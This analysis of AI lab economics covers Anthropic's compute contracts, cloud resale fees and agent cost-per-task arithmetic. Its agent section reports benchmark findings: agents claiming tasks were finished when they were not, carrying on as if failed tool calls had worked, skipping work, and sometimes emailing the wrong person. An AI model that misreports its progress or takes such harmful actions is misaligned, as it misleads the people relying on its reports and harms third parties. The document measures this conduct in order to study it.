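Data centre developers can afford to pay far more than the usual price for electricity that is available now, for instance by installing gas turbines on site. Generators compete in many places, but usually only one company owns the local wires, and regulators often set its charges. That company's bargaining power over a data centre comes from the queue for a connection. A lab can get around the queue by looking for sites in several regions, or by renting from someone who already has a connection. Connected sites are scarce, so their owners can charge higher rent.

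### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Some of Anthropic's largest contracts are much firmer than others. The cloud figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
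| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | – | Apparently none |

The three cloud contracts are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Google's minimum rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first two versions of the prospectus. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions.

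If Anthropic uses all the capacity Amazon has offered, it will probably pay far more than the $110 billion minimum. The contract gives it up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The minimum averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for less than one gigawatt at the illustrative rent. Amazon's Trainium chips may well be cheaper than Nvidia's, but probably not five times cheaper.

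SpaceX is the most expensive supplier by the month. Its bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. The minimum payments owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year.

Anthropic can end its agreements with SpaceX more easily than those with its other large suppliers. The initial terms of the two main agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can threaten to cancel to get a lower price if compute is plentiful by then, but SpaceX can do the same to get a higher price if compute is still scarce. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX first when cheaper capacity arrives, but much of that capacity won't be ready until later.

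### Why the totals differ

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total, $ billion | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | Cloud contracts, including those with Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| 517 | Compute deals made over eleven months | The Information |
| 542–567 | $417 billion of agreements, plus the extra TPU capacity | Forlini |
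| 630 | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| 671.5 | Signed contracts at face value, including maximum amounts | AIStockWire |
| up to 750 | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
| about 800 | A rounded total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, 2 November | Rijo |
| 900.9 | The same, 10 November | EconoTimes |

The $517 billion comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which describes a scramble for capacity after unexpected demand for Claude's coding and office agents. The newest and most complete total, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), includes a small amount of non-compute spending.

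AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable, which agrees with Tully's estimate of 70% of $630 billion. The cloud minimums account for $276.2 billion of that, and Broadcom's leases would make up nearly all the rest. AIStockWire lists another $218 billion that Anthropic could cancel in part.

The prospectus breaks down the $895.4 billion differently. About $213.8 billion either depends on conditions that suppliers haven't yet met, such as finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining $681.6 billion is subject to neither. Non-cancellable commitments therefore total between $442 billion and $682 billion, depending on contract terms that Anthropic hasn't described individually.

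OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has published no prospectus. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of its contracts and Microsoft for $250 billion, but AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for most of the total.

### A stress test

Anthropic's customers have committed much less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. It had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of June, about 15% of the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers in the twelve months from October. Most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Kahn quotes, that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

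Compute costs were 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If they stay fixed while revenue falls by a fraction f,

new share = old share / (1 − f)

A 30% fall gives 0.55 / 0.70, so compute would take 79% of revenue. Starting from the third quarter's 58%, it would take 83%.

For every $100 of first-half revenue, Anthropic spent $55 on compute and $49 on everything else, including an estimated $8 on resellers' fees. If revenue fell to $70, those fees would shrink with sales to about $6. If all other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $32, or roughly 45% of its revenue.

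Half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute was under short-term contracts. In the same stress test, its revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to $11.9 billion. If it could drop all $5.0 billion of short-term compute, the remaining $4.9 billion would take only 41% of the reduced revenue. However, Anthropic would need some warning, and it would have to operate with half as much compute.

This flexibility will soon shrink. Only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the year from October are conditional or open to termination, on the figures from Cape Fear Advisors. A fall in revenue isn't even necessary to cause trouble, because Anthropic has ordered compute for a much bigger company than it was in the third quarter:

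| Revenue over the year from October 2026 | $ billion | Compute payments as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% below the third-quarter rate | 47.5 | 149% |
| Flat at the third-quarter rate | 67.8 | 104% |
| Growth keeps slowing (Cape Fear Advisors) | 81.7 | 87% |
| Enough to keep compute at 55% | 128.5 | 55% |
| Growth stays at the third-quarter pace (Cape Fear Advisors) | 193.6 | 37% |

Some payments may cover compute that Anthropic uses later, so these shares aren't exact forecasts of its costs. Revenue had probably risen above the third-quarter rate by the end of October, when Sacra put the run rate at $80 billion. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, compute would still equal 88% of it.

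Anthropic's bills grow after the first year. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030. Excluding the first year, that averages $117 billion a year. To keep that to 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $202 billion a year, three times the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic could pay its compute bill for a little over two years with no revenue, if it had no other expenses. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised $93.5 billion before fees by selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

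Credit from Anthropic's suppliers is less dependable. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that Google can delay the money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, which is when Anthropic would need it. Another $15 billion from Amazon becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, so it helps Anthropic more when the company is growing than when it is shrinking. Amazon can also recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

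Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth case near the tenth percentile, EconoTimes reports. If its forecasts are sound, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be even lower. But forecasts in this business have been poor. Anthropic underestimated demand in 2026, and it could also overestimate it.

### Who gains from long commitments?

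Committing early can be a good bet. Suppose compute costs $1 under a long contract and $1.50 at short notice. Reserving it in advance pays if

chance of needing it > long-term price / short-term price

or 67% in this case. If no short-term compute is available at all, the lab loses the sale. At an 85% gross margin, a dollar spent on inference brings in almost $7 of revenue, so it is worth reserving capacity that the lab has only a 15% chance of needing.

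Anthropic's results support this view. It spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributed the fall to sales growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. In the third quarter, having reserved too little capacity hurt the company.

Long commitments do leave labs with the risk, as the opposite view holds, because a supplier with a take-or-pay contract gets paid even if the lab's customers leave, as long as the lab stays solvent. But they don't give suppliers all the benefits of AI's growth, because a fixed price lets the lab keep the gain when demand rises. Suppliers share in that gain mainly by charging more for extra capacity and by owning shares in the lab. Rijo reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026.

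A good price for chips can become a bad one when better chips arrive. SemiAnalysis estimated that tokens from Nvidia's GB300 systems cost about a tenth as much as those from an H100. A lab that has leased specific chips for five years may be stuck with them while competitors buy better ones. A minimum-spending commitment to a cloud provider is safer if the lab can spend the money on newer chips. Anthropic's $161.2 billion of equipment leases could therefore be riskier than its larger commitments to cloud providers.

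Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the labs are in a bad position whatever contracts they sign, "sandwiched" between customers who can switch instantly and monopoly suppliers. They expect most of the profit to go to hardware companies and to businesses that use AI. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in a quarter when Anthropic made a loss, which is strong evidence for their prediction about hardware companies.

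Not every supplier is a monopolist, though. Anthropic can choose among four kinds of chip and several clouds, and landlords compete for its leases. All these suppliers are currently short of capacity, but the shortage would end if they built enough. Having several sources would then help Anthropic much more in negotiating new contracts, although it would still owe the minimums in its old ones.

A glut would also lower costs for other labs, and competition could force them all to pass the savings on to customers. Businesses that use AI could then end up with much of the profit, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect. A lab would keep more of the savings if its compute became cheaper than its competitors', which is a good reason to spend years learning to use every supplier's chips.

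## Cloud providers as resellers of AI models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep part of the price when they resell Anthropic's models. In the first half of 2026, they kept about twice as much of each dollar as in 2025.

### Why companies buy through their cloud

The insurer whose engineer used Claude could have bought it directly from Anthropic. That would have required lawyers to negotiate a new contract covering who is liable if something goes wrong, and a security review of how Anthropic stores data and who can see it. In a regulated business this can take months. AWS passed those checks years ago. The insurer can turn on Claude in its existing AWS account, with the usual access controls, and pay for it through its regular AWS bill.

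Spending commitments often give large customers another reason to buy models through a cloud provider. Cloud providers give discounts to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Suppose the insurer has committed $10 million this year but needs only $9.4 million of storage and computing. It owes AWS the other $600,000 anyway. If Claude counts towards the minimum, as models sold through a cloud usually do, the first $600,000 of Claude costs the insurer nothing extra, which Anthropic could match in a direct sale only by providing the same usage for free.

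This advantage ends once the insurer has used up its commitment, and the biggest users of Claude have more reason to deal with Anthropic directly. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September. At that size, even a modest discount justifies a few months of legal work.

### How much goes through the clouds

Anthropic made $7.8 billion through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, which was 48% of its revenue. According to 龙, the share was 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, so it has almost stopped rising. The 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google, while the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft.

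The cloud provider bills the customer, deducts its fee and passes on the rest, according to *Sing Tao Daily*'s *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026). At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. A dispute with either company could therefore delay payments to Anthropic even if every customer paid on time.

### What the clouds keep

Amazon has received about half of Anthropic's gross profit from Claude sales through AWS, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*. Gross profit here is the revenue left after Anthropic pays for the computers that run Claude. Anthropic forecast that it would pay resellers $1.9 billion in 2026 and $6.4 billion in 2027, according to the same report.

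Anthropic passed the 2026 forecast by June. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that help sell its models, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, so its channel partner fees for the first half of 2026 must be between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion.

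Cloud providers seem to receive nearly all of Anthropic's channel fees, judging by the 2025 figures. The fees rose by $341 million that year, and Reuters estimated the payments to Amazon and Google alone at $351 million. *Sing Tao Daily* counts the three cloud providers among the channel partners, and 龙 confirms that resale fees are in the sales and partnerships line. Haranas discusses channel partners mainly as consultancies such as Caylent, and points out that Anthropic reports its spending on cloud providers elsewhere, but that applies only to the compute it buys from them.

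On that basis, the cloud providers kept about $2.75 billion of $7.8 billion, or 35 cents of each dollar, compared with 16 cents in 2025. AWS would now keep about 10 cents, instead of 5, of the 30 cents the engineer's request cost. Anthropic's 85% gross margin falls to about 68% after the cloud providers take their share.

A profit-sharing deal explains most of the increase. If a cloud takes a share s of gross profit, then

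fee as a share of the price = s × gross margin

If s is one-half, a fee of 16% implies a gross margin of 32%, which is plausible for 2025, when Anthropic's margin started very low and improved quickly. At a margin of 85%, the fee would be 42.5%. The actual fee was 35%, so the clouds together took about 41% of the gross profit, perhaps because Google and Microsoft accept less than Amazon does. The prospectus, as quoted by Haranas, also warns that sales and partnership costs may vary with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service", whereas a flat commission on the price wouldn't.

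If Anthropic cuts the cost of running Claude on work sold through AWS by $10, it keeps only about $5 of the saving. AWS also bears half of any price cut, so the price war of summer 2026 hurt Anthropic less than its list prices suggest.

The fee also affects comparisons with OpenAI, which counts only its own share of sales made through a cloud. According to a Reuters report cited by 龙, OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that its method follows accounting standards because the company sets the price and delivers the service, and both claims can be right. By OpenAI's method, Anthropic's first-half revenue would have been about $13.5 billion instead of $16.3 billion.

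Is 35 cents in the dollar too much to pay? On $100 of direct sales Anthropic keeps $85 after inference, and on $100 through a cloud it keeps $50. Without the clouds it would lose some of those sales and make the rest directly. Ignoring the cost of its own sales staff, selling through a cloud pays if

share of sales it would otherwise lose > fee / gross margin

which is 35 / 85, or 41%. That seems likely for a mid-sized insurer with unspent AWS commitments, but much less likely for a software company that already has a contract with Anthropic.

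### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and receives a share of its revenue. Press reports have put that share at 20% and said it applies to OpenAI's sales in general, including those Microsoft has no part in.

Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and was owed another $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). In the next quarter, it took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft doesn't say how much of this money is revenue share and how much is payment for computing. A 20% share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would be $2.6 billion. Even if OpenAI's revenue had doubled since, computing would still account for most of the $24.1 billion.

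The two companies revised their agreement in April 2026. 陆 reports that OpenAI can now offer its models on other clouds, which the earlier terms had restricted.

### The double margin

The way a lab and a cloud divide the money can also change the price that customers pay. Suppose each job costs $20 to run, and customers buy

q = 100 − p

jobs at a price of p dollars. A single company that both makes and sells the model earns (p − 20)(100 − p). This is largest halfway between 20 and 100, at a price of $60. The company sells 40 jobs and earns $1,600.

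Now let a lab sell to a cloud at a wholesale price w, and let the cloud set the final price. The cloud treats w as its cost, so it picks the point halfway between w and 100:

p = (100 + w) / 2

It then sells (100 − w) / 2 jobs, and the lab earns

(w − 20)(100 − w) / 2

The lab's profit is highest at w = 60. The cloud adds its own markup and charges $80 per job, so customers buy only 20 jobs. The lab earns $800 and the cloud $400, so together they make $400 less than the single company did, and customers pay $20 more for each job. Economists call this double marginalisation.

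The cloud provider ignores the lab's profit when it sets its price. If it cut the price from $80 to $79, it would sell one more job, but its own profit would fall by $1, to $399, while the lab's would rise by $40. The provider has no reason to make the cut unless the contract gives it some of that $40.

| Arrangement | Final price | Jobs sold | Lab's profit | Cloud's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
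| One company | $60 | 40 | – | – | $1,600 |
| Gross profit split in half | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Cloud takes 20% of revenue | $62.50 | 37.5 | $1,125 | $469 | $1,594 |
| Wholesale price of $40 | $70 | 30 | $600 | $900 | $1,500 |
| Wholesale price of $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |

Sharing gross profit solves the problem because the price that maximises the total profit also maximises each company's half. Both companies therefore want to charge $60, whichever of them sets the price. A share of revenue, like Microsoft's, raises the price slightly because the lab keeps only 80 cents of each dollar and so must charge $25 to cover its $20 cost.

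In this example, the lab earns $800 whether it splits the gross profit equally with the cloud or charges a wholesale price of $60. With an equal split, the cloud therefore gets the whole benefit of cooperating. The lab gains from sharing only if it keeps more than half of the gross profit, as Anthropic seems to have done on average in the first half of 2026. With 59%, the lab would earn $944.

A wholesale price can also work if the lab charges only its cost for each job and takes its profit as a fixed fee. If the lab charges $20 a job plus $1,000 up front, the cloud still charges customers $60 a job, and the lab makes a profit of $1,000 and the cloud $600. But setting the fee requires guessing the size of the market, which is hard when sales grow fourteenfold in a year.

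Cloud providers that resell Claude probably add little markup on top of Anthropic's currently. Anthropic sets the price, and closed models cost about the same wherever customers buy them. A cloud provider that added a markup would also lose some customers to Anthropic's own website.

### Claude inside Amazon's products

Amazon also uses Claude in its own products, including the coding agent Kiro, the workplace assistant Quick and Alexa for Shopping. Amazon decides what customers pay for these products, so it could add a second markup.

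Until now, Amazon has paid for this use by the hour of computing. Under terms renegotiated in 2026, it will pay by the token from 2027, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes. The report's sources thought the change could significantly raise Amazon's costs, but an Amazon spokesperson said, "It's incorrect that changes from our expanded collaboration will increase ..." Anthropic added that the cost of doing work with Claude falls with every generation.

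Neither company has published the new rates, but even if the change leaves Amazon's bill the same at first, it could cost Amazon money later. Suppose an hour of computing costs Amazon $10 and produces two million tokens. A price of $5 per million tokens would then leave its costs unchanged. If engineers later improve the software so that the same hour produces four million tokens, Amazon's cost would fall to $2.50 per million under the old terms. Under the new terms, it would stay at $5 until Anthropic chose to lower it, and Anthropic would get the saving. Software improvements of this size are common, so who benefits from them may matter more than the starting price.

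Token pricing may also bring back the double margin. When Amazon pays by the hour, each extra Kiro job costs Amazon roughly as much as the computing it uses. If the token price includes a profit for Anthropic, Amazon will treat that profit as a cost and add its own markup. Kiro would then cost more and its customers would use it less, unless the contract includes volume discounts or profit sharing.

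Amazon can also use less Claude. In June, at least six months before the new terms start, it was already considering cheaper alternatives, including OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026). Parekh's quotations describe Amazon engineers who trained smaller models to imitate Claude, partly because they feared it would become more expensive. Amazon has some rights to do this for internal use. In the example above, such substitutes would make demand more sensitive to price, which would lower the lab's best wholesale price below $60.

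### Who needs whom

Anthropic kept about $3.9 billion from marketplace sales in the first half of 2026, after paying for inference and the clouds' fees. Its company-wide adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion, so losing half of its marketplace sales, with no direct sales to replace them, would have led to an adjusted operating loss. *Sing Tao Daily* reports that Anthropic also depends on the same cloud providers for much of its compute, and that moving that work to another cloud would take time and money and could make its models run less efficiently.

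Cloud providers depend on AI labs mostly as buyers of computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, over three times what it paid in resale fees, though some of the compute spending went to other suppliers. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the orders AWS has yet to deliver. Microsoft is even more exposed to OpenAI, which 陆 estimates supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June.

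Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to be careful. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, mostly from that investment. According to Zinner, Amazon's agreements with Anthropic cap the stake at 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. At 12%, Amazon effectively pays 12 cents of every extra dollar it takes from Anthropic in fees and keeps the other 88, so the stake softens the conflict only slightly.

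Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other, but their relationship has been strained. Anthropic was frustrated that AWS engineers were slow to add new Claude features to Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells models, while Amazon's engineers wanted more freedom to customise Claude. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised security concerns about Anthropic's newest models in a call with White House officials. The Information reported that the call contributed to the government restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw those models for several weeks.

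A cloud provider could probably survive a break with Anthropic more easily than Anthropic could, because the provider has other businesses and can sell other models. But a break would hurt both sides, and cloud providers would lose more if a lab couldn't pay for its computers than if it sold fewer tokens through their marketplaces.

### Selling through three clouds

A lab on several clouds can bargain harder with each of them. Suppose that Claude could earn $100 of gross profit from AWS's customers, and that Anthropic and AWS split equally whatever they gain by reaching a deal:

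lab's share = lab's fallback + (100 − lab's fallback − cloud's fallback) / 2

Each side's fallback is what it would earn from those customers without a deal. If Claude were available only through AWS, and AWS had no good substitute for it, both fallbacks would be zero and the lab would get $50.

Suppose Anthropic also sells directly and through two other clouds. If 40% of AWS's customers would follow Claude to those channels, and Anthropic kept 60% of the gross profit on those sales, its fallback would be $24.

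| Situation | Lab's fallback | AWS's fallback | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only on AWS | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| Claude also sold elsewhere | $24 | $0 | $62 |
| AWS also has a weak substitute | $24 | $10 | $57 |
| AWS also has a strong substitute | $24 | $30 | $47 |

The last row shows the result if the other 60% of customers accept an OpenAI model and AWS keeps half the gross profit on it. The lab then does slightly worse than it did with a single cloud, even though it now sells through three. AWS moved towards this position in 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell its models.

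*AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described itself as the only company with frontier models on all three big clouds. This advantage shrinks as OpenAI's models spread to more clouds. A cloud provider that offers both labs' models can steer customers towards whichever lab pays it more, as long as the customers don't mind.

The 40% in the example is also more likely to come from direct sales than from the other clouds. A bank with years of data on AWS won't move to Google for one model, but it could sign a contract with Anthropic and leave everything else on AWS. Anthropic has an advantage in direct sales because it can offer new features on its own platform without waiting for a cloud's engineers to add them.

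Having several resellers can also remove the double margin. If Anthropic charged three clouds the same wholesale price of $60 and customers bought from the cheapest, competition would push the final price close to $60, and Anthropic would earn almost the whole $1,600. Most companies buy from the cloud they already use, though, so each cloud would keep some of its markup.

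## What makes a model suitable for agents

An agent repairing the insurer's billing program might take fifty steps. At each step it sends a request to the model, waits for the reply and runs a tool, such as a file search or a test. A model suits this work if it replies quickly, uses tools reliably, keeps to the task through a long run and rereads earlier text at low cost. Buyers can measure each of these properties and combine most of them in one figure, the cost per completed task, which is the total spent on attempts, checks and retries divided by the number of tasks finished correctly.

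### Delay at every step

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question may not mind whether the answer takes five seconds or fifteen. Over fifty steps, that is the difference between four minutes and more than twelve. An agent can rarely take its steps all at once, because each one depends on the result of the one before, so

time per task = number of steps × (model's delay + tool's delay)

Most of an agent's delay tends to come from the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, estimated that tools took only about 12% of the time agents spent preparing financial models and board presentations. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, which comes to 25 minutes of writing, plus 3 minutes for tools. If it wrote twice as fast, or half as much, it would finish in about 16 minutes.

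A quick reply is less useful if the model needs many more steps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models 77 long technical tasks, with a limit of three hours each. MiniMax M3 took 23 seconds a step and Tencent's Hy4 took 141. But on the tasks they solved, MiniMax M3 needed a median of 218 steps and Hy4 only 58. Multiplying the two gives roughly 84 minutes for MiniMax M3 and 136 for Hy4, so a model six times slower per step was only about 60% slower per task. (Several of the authors work at Tencent.)

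Taking few steps can also mean skipping work. On a test of office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. Astra scored lower, although it does better than Sol on most other tests.

### Reading the same text again

Each of an agent's requests repeats the conversation so far. If that conversation starts with c tokens and each step adds a, then over n steps the model reads

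n × c + a × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. Starting with 10,000 tokens and adding 2,000 a step, an agent reads 2.95 million tokens in fifty steps and 10.9 million in a hundred. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the reading.

Measurements fit this pattern. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, about 97% of all tokens were input. Li and colleagues found that the first three hours of a run accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of the cost, compared with the 11%, 33% and 56% that the formula predicts for an agent that works at a steady pace and starts with almost no text. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, agents are a large part of why weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

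Caching makes this rereading affordable. A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and the provider can store them. If the next request begins with the same text, the model only has to process what is new. If the fifty-step agent also writes 500 tokens a step, the job costs $12.30 without caching and $1.50 with it at Opus 5.5's prices.

Cached text makes up 96% of the input in this example but only 38% of the bill. Woolf's much higher estimate of its share of spending may therefore be its share of tokens instead.

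The cache has to be reliable as well as cheap. According to Woolf, 90–100% of requests find their text in the cache, depending on the provider. If a tenth of the repeated text in the example missed the cache, the bill would rise from $1.50 to $2.58. Doubling the price of cached text would add only about half that increase.

### Using tools and knowing when to stop

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each model as an agent twenty times on each of 507 office jobs, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. A simulated customer gave some of the facts only when the agent asked. Software then checked the company's records, so an agent that announced a refund but changed the wrong order would fail.

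On average, about 80% of failures involved tools, and for Claude Opus 5 the share was 96%. Typically a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent didn't recover, sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked. In another 10% of failures, on average, the agent used a tool successfully but left the wrong information in the records. For the strongest models, reliable tool use therefore mostly means recovering when something goes wrong.

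Some of an agent's mistakes do damage. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 office tasks but took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of them. At that rate, a company running a thousand such tasks a day would have about 19 of these incidents daily.

On long runs, agents can also stop too early. In the three-hour tests, whenever an agent announced that it had finished, software checked the work and sent it back if it was unfinished. Astra typically first announced that it had finished after seven minutes, and it averaged 24 such announcements on tasks it never solved. Across all the models, 92% of these announcements came in runs that never passed, so an agent's report is poor evidence that the work is complete.

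### The cost of a completed task

Let m be the cost of the model for one attempt, k the cost of checking the result, and p the chance of success. If retries are independent, meaning that one failure says nothing about the next attempt, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average. Then

expected cost per completed task = (m + k) / p

A fast model might cost $0.20 an attempt and succeed 60% of the time, while a frontier model might cost $1.50 an attempt and succeed 95% of the time.

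| Checking cost per attempt | Fast model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.33 | $1.58 |
| $1 | $2.00 | $2.63 |
| $2 | $3.67 | $3.68 |
| $3 | $5.33 | $4.74 |
| $10 | $17.00 | $12.11 |

The fast model is cheaper overall if checking costs less than about $2, which pays for two minutes of the insurer's engineer's time at the $60 an hour assumed earlier. This makes it the better buy when software can do the checking, for instance by running tests the company already has. If a person has to read a contract or inspect a spreadsheet, the frontier model is very likely cheaper.

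The stronger model's advantage grows when failures do damage. If each failed attempt costs F to put right, the expected cost per completed task rises by F(1 − p) / p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. For each completed task, the fast model fails 0.67 times on average and the frontier model 0.05 times, so damage of $5 per failure adds $3.33 and $0.26 respectively. With $3 of checking per attempt as well, the totals are $8.67 for the fast model and $5.00 for the frontier model. A dollar of damage per failure changes the cost difference by as much as a dollar of checking per attempt, so the frontier model is cheaper once the two together exceed about $2.

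Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, applied a formula of this kind to list prices from July. Assuming that each failure cost $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time, Rolfes estimated that finishing a task cost $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with Meta's Muse Spark, even though Muse Spark's list price was much lower.

That result depends on assumed success rates of 90% and 75%. Rolfes calculates that if the gap were only five points, a failure would have to cost nearly $8 before Opus was worth its price. Rolfes also assumed that every model uses the same number of tokens per attempt, but in the three-hour tests the average ranged from 4.4 million tokens a task for Hy4 to 71 million for MiniMax M3. A company therefore needs to measure both success and cost on its own work. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar recommends doing so,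 and counts employees' time, review and rework in the cost.

### Small errors over many steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and a single error ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability rⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

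Models that score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps look almost the same. On tasks of 100 steps, the weaker model finishes 37% and the stronger one 90%. That means 2.7 attempts per completed task for the weaker model and 1.1 for the stronger one, so even if checking the results were free, a buyer could pay nearly two and a half times as much per attempt for the stronger model without spending more per completed task.

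The table understates how often agents succeed when they can notice their own mistakes. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that goes wrong on 0.1%. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get the next fifty steps wrong, while another run has no errors. So for the same average error rate, more runs finish without errors than the table suggests.

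### When trying again doesn't help

Retries aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again. In the office tests, Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row on about 0.03% of jobs, but it did so on 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts but failed all twenty on about 11% of jobs.

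The simple formula therefore understates the cost of retries. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the fast model succeeds on 95% of attempts at them, while the other half are hard and it succeeds on 25%. Its average success rate is still 60%, but it needs an average of 2.5 attempts per completed task, not 1.7. With $3 of checking per attempt, the cost per completed task rises from $5.33 to $8.08. If the model can't do some of the tasks at all, no number of retries will complete them.

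Repeated runs also show differences between models that a single attempt doesn't. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was nine points behind Opus 5 on single attempts, but it completed only 17.6% of jobs on all twenty tries, 30 points behind Opus. A company that gives an agent the same job every morning would notice the 30-point gap more than the nine-point one.

### Routing

A fast model that fails at a task once is likely to fail again, so it often makes sense to send the next attempt to a stronger model. This is a form of routing, which means automatically sending each request to the cheapest model judged good enough for it.

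With the prices above and an automatic check that costs 10 cents, the frontier model alone costs $1.68 per completed task. Letting the fast model try first, and passing only its failures to the frontier model, costs $0.97, a saving of 42%. But the tasks passed on are probably harder, and if the frontier model succeeds on only 80% of attempts at them, the cost rises to $1.10 and the saving falls to 35%. A poor check would do more harm, because it would accept bad work.

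GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a router for coding agents that chooses among three arrangements. One model may do the whole task, a cheap model may try first with a stronger one in reserve, or one model may write the code and revise it after a model from another family has reviewed it. GitHub compared the system with Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks and counted the cost of every draft, review and retry:

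| Coding test | Estimated cost | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

Most users will probably see smaller savings, because GitHub tuned the router on the same three tests and reported the best version. The saving was also smallest on DeepSWE, which has the hardest tasks. In an outside test in October, Artificial Analysis found that the released product, Copilot Fusion, scored two points below Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task.

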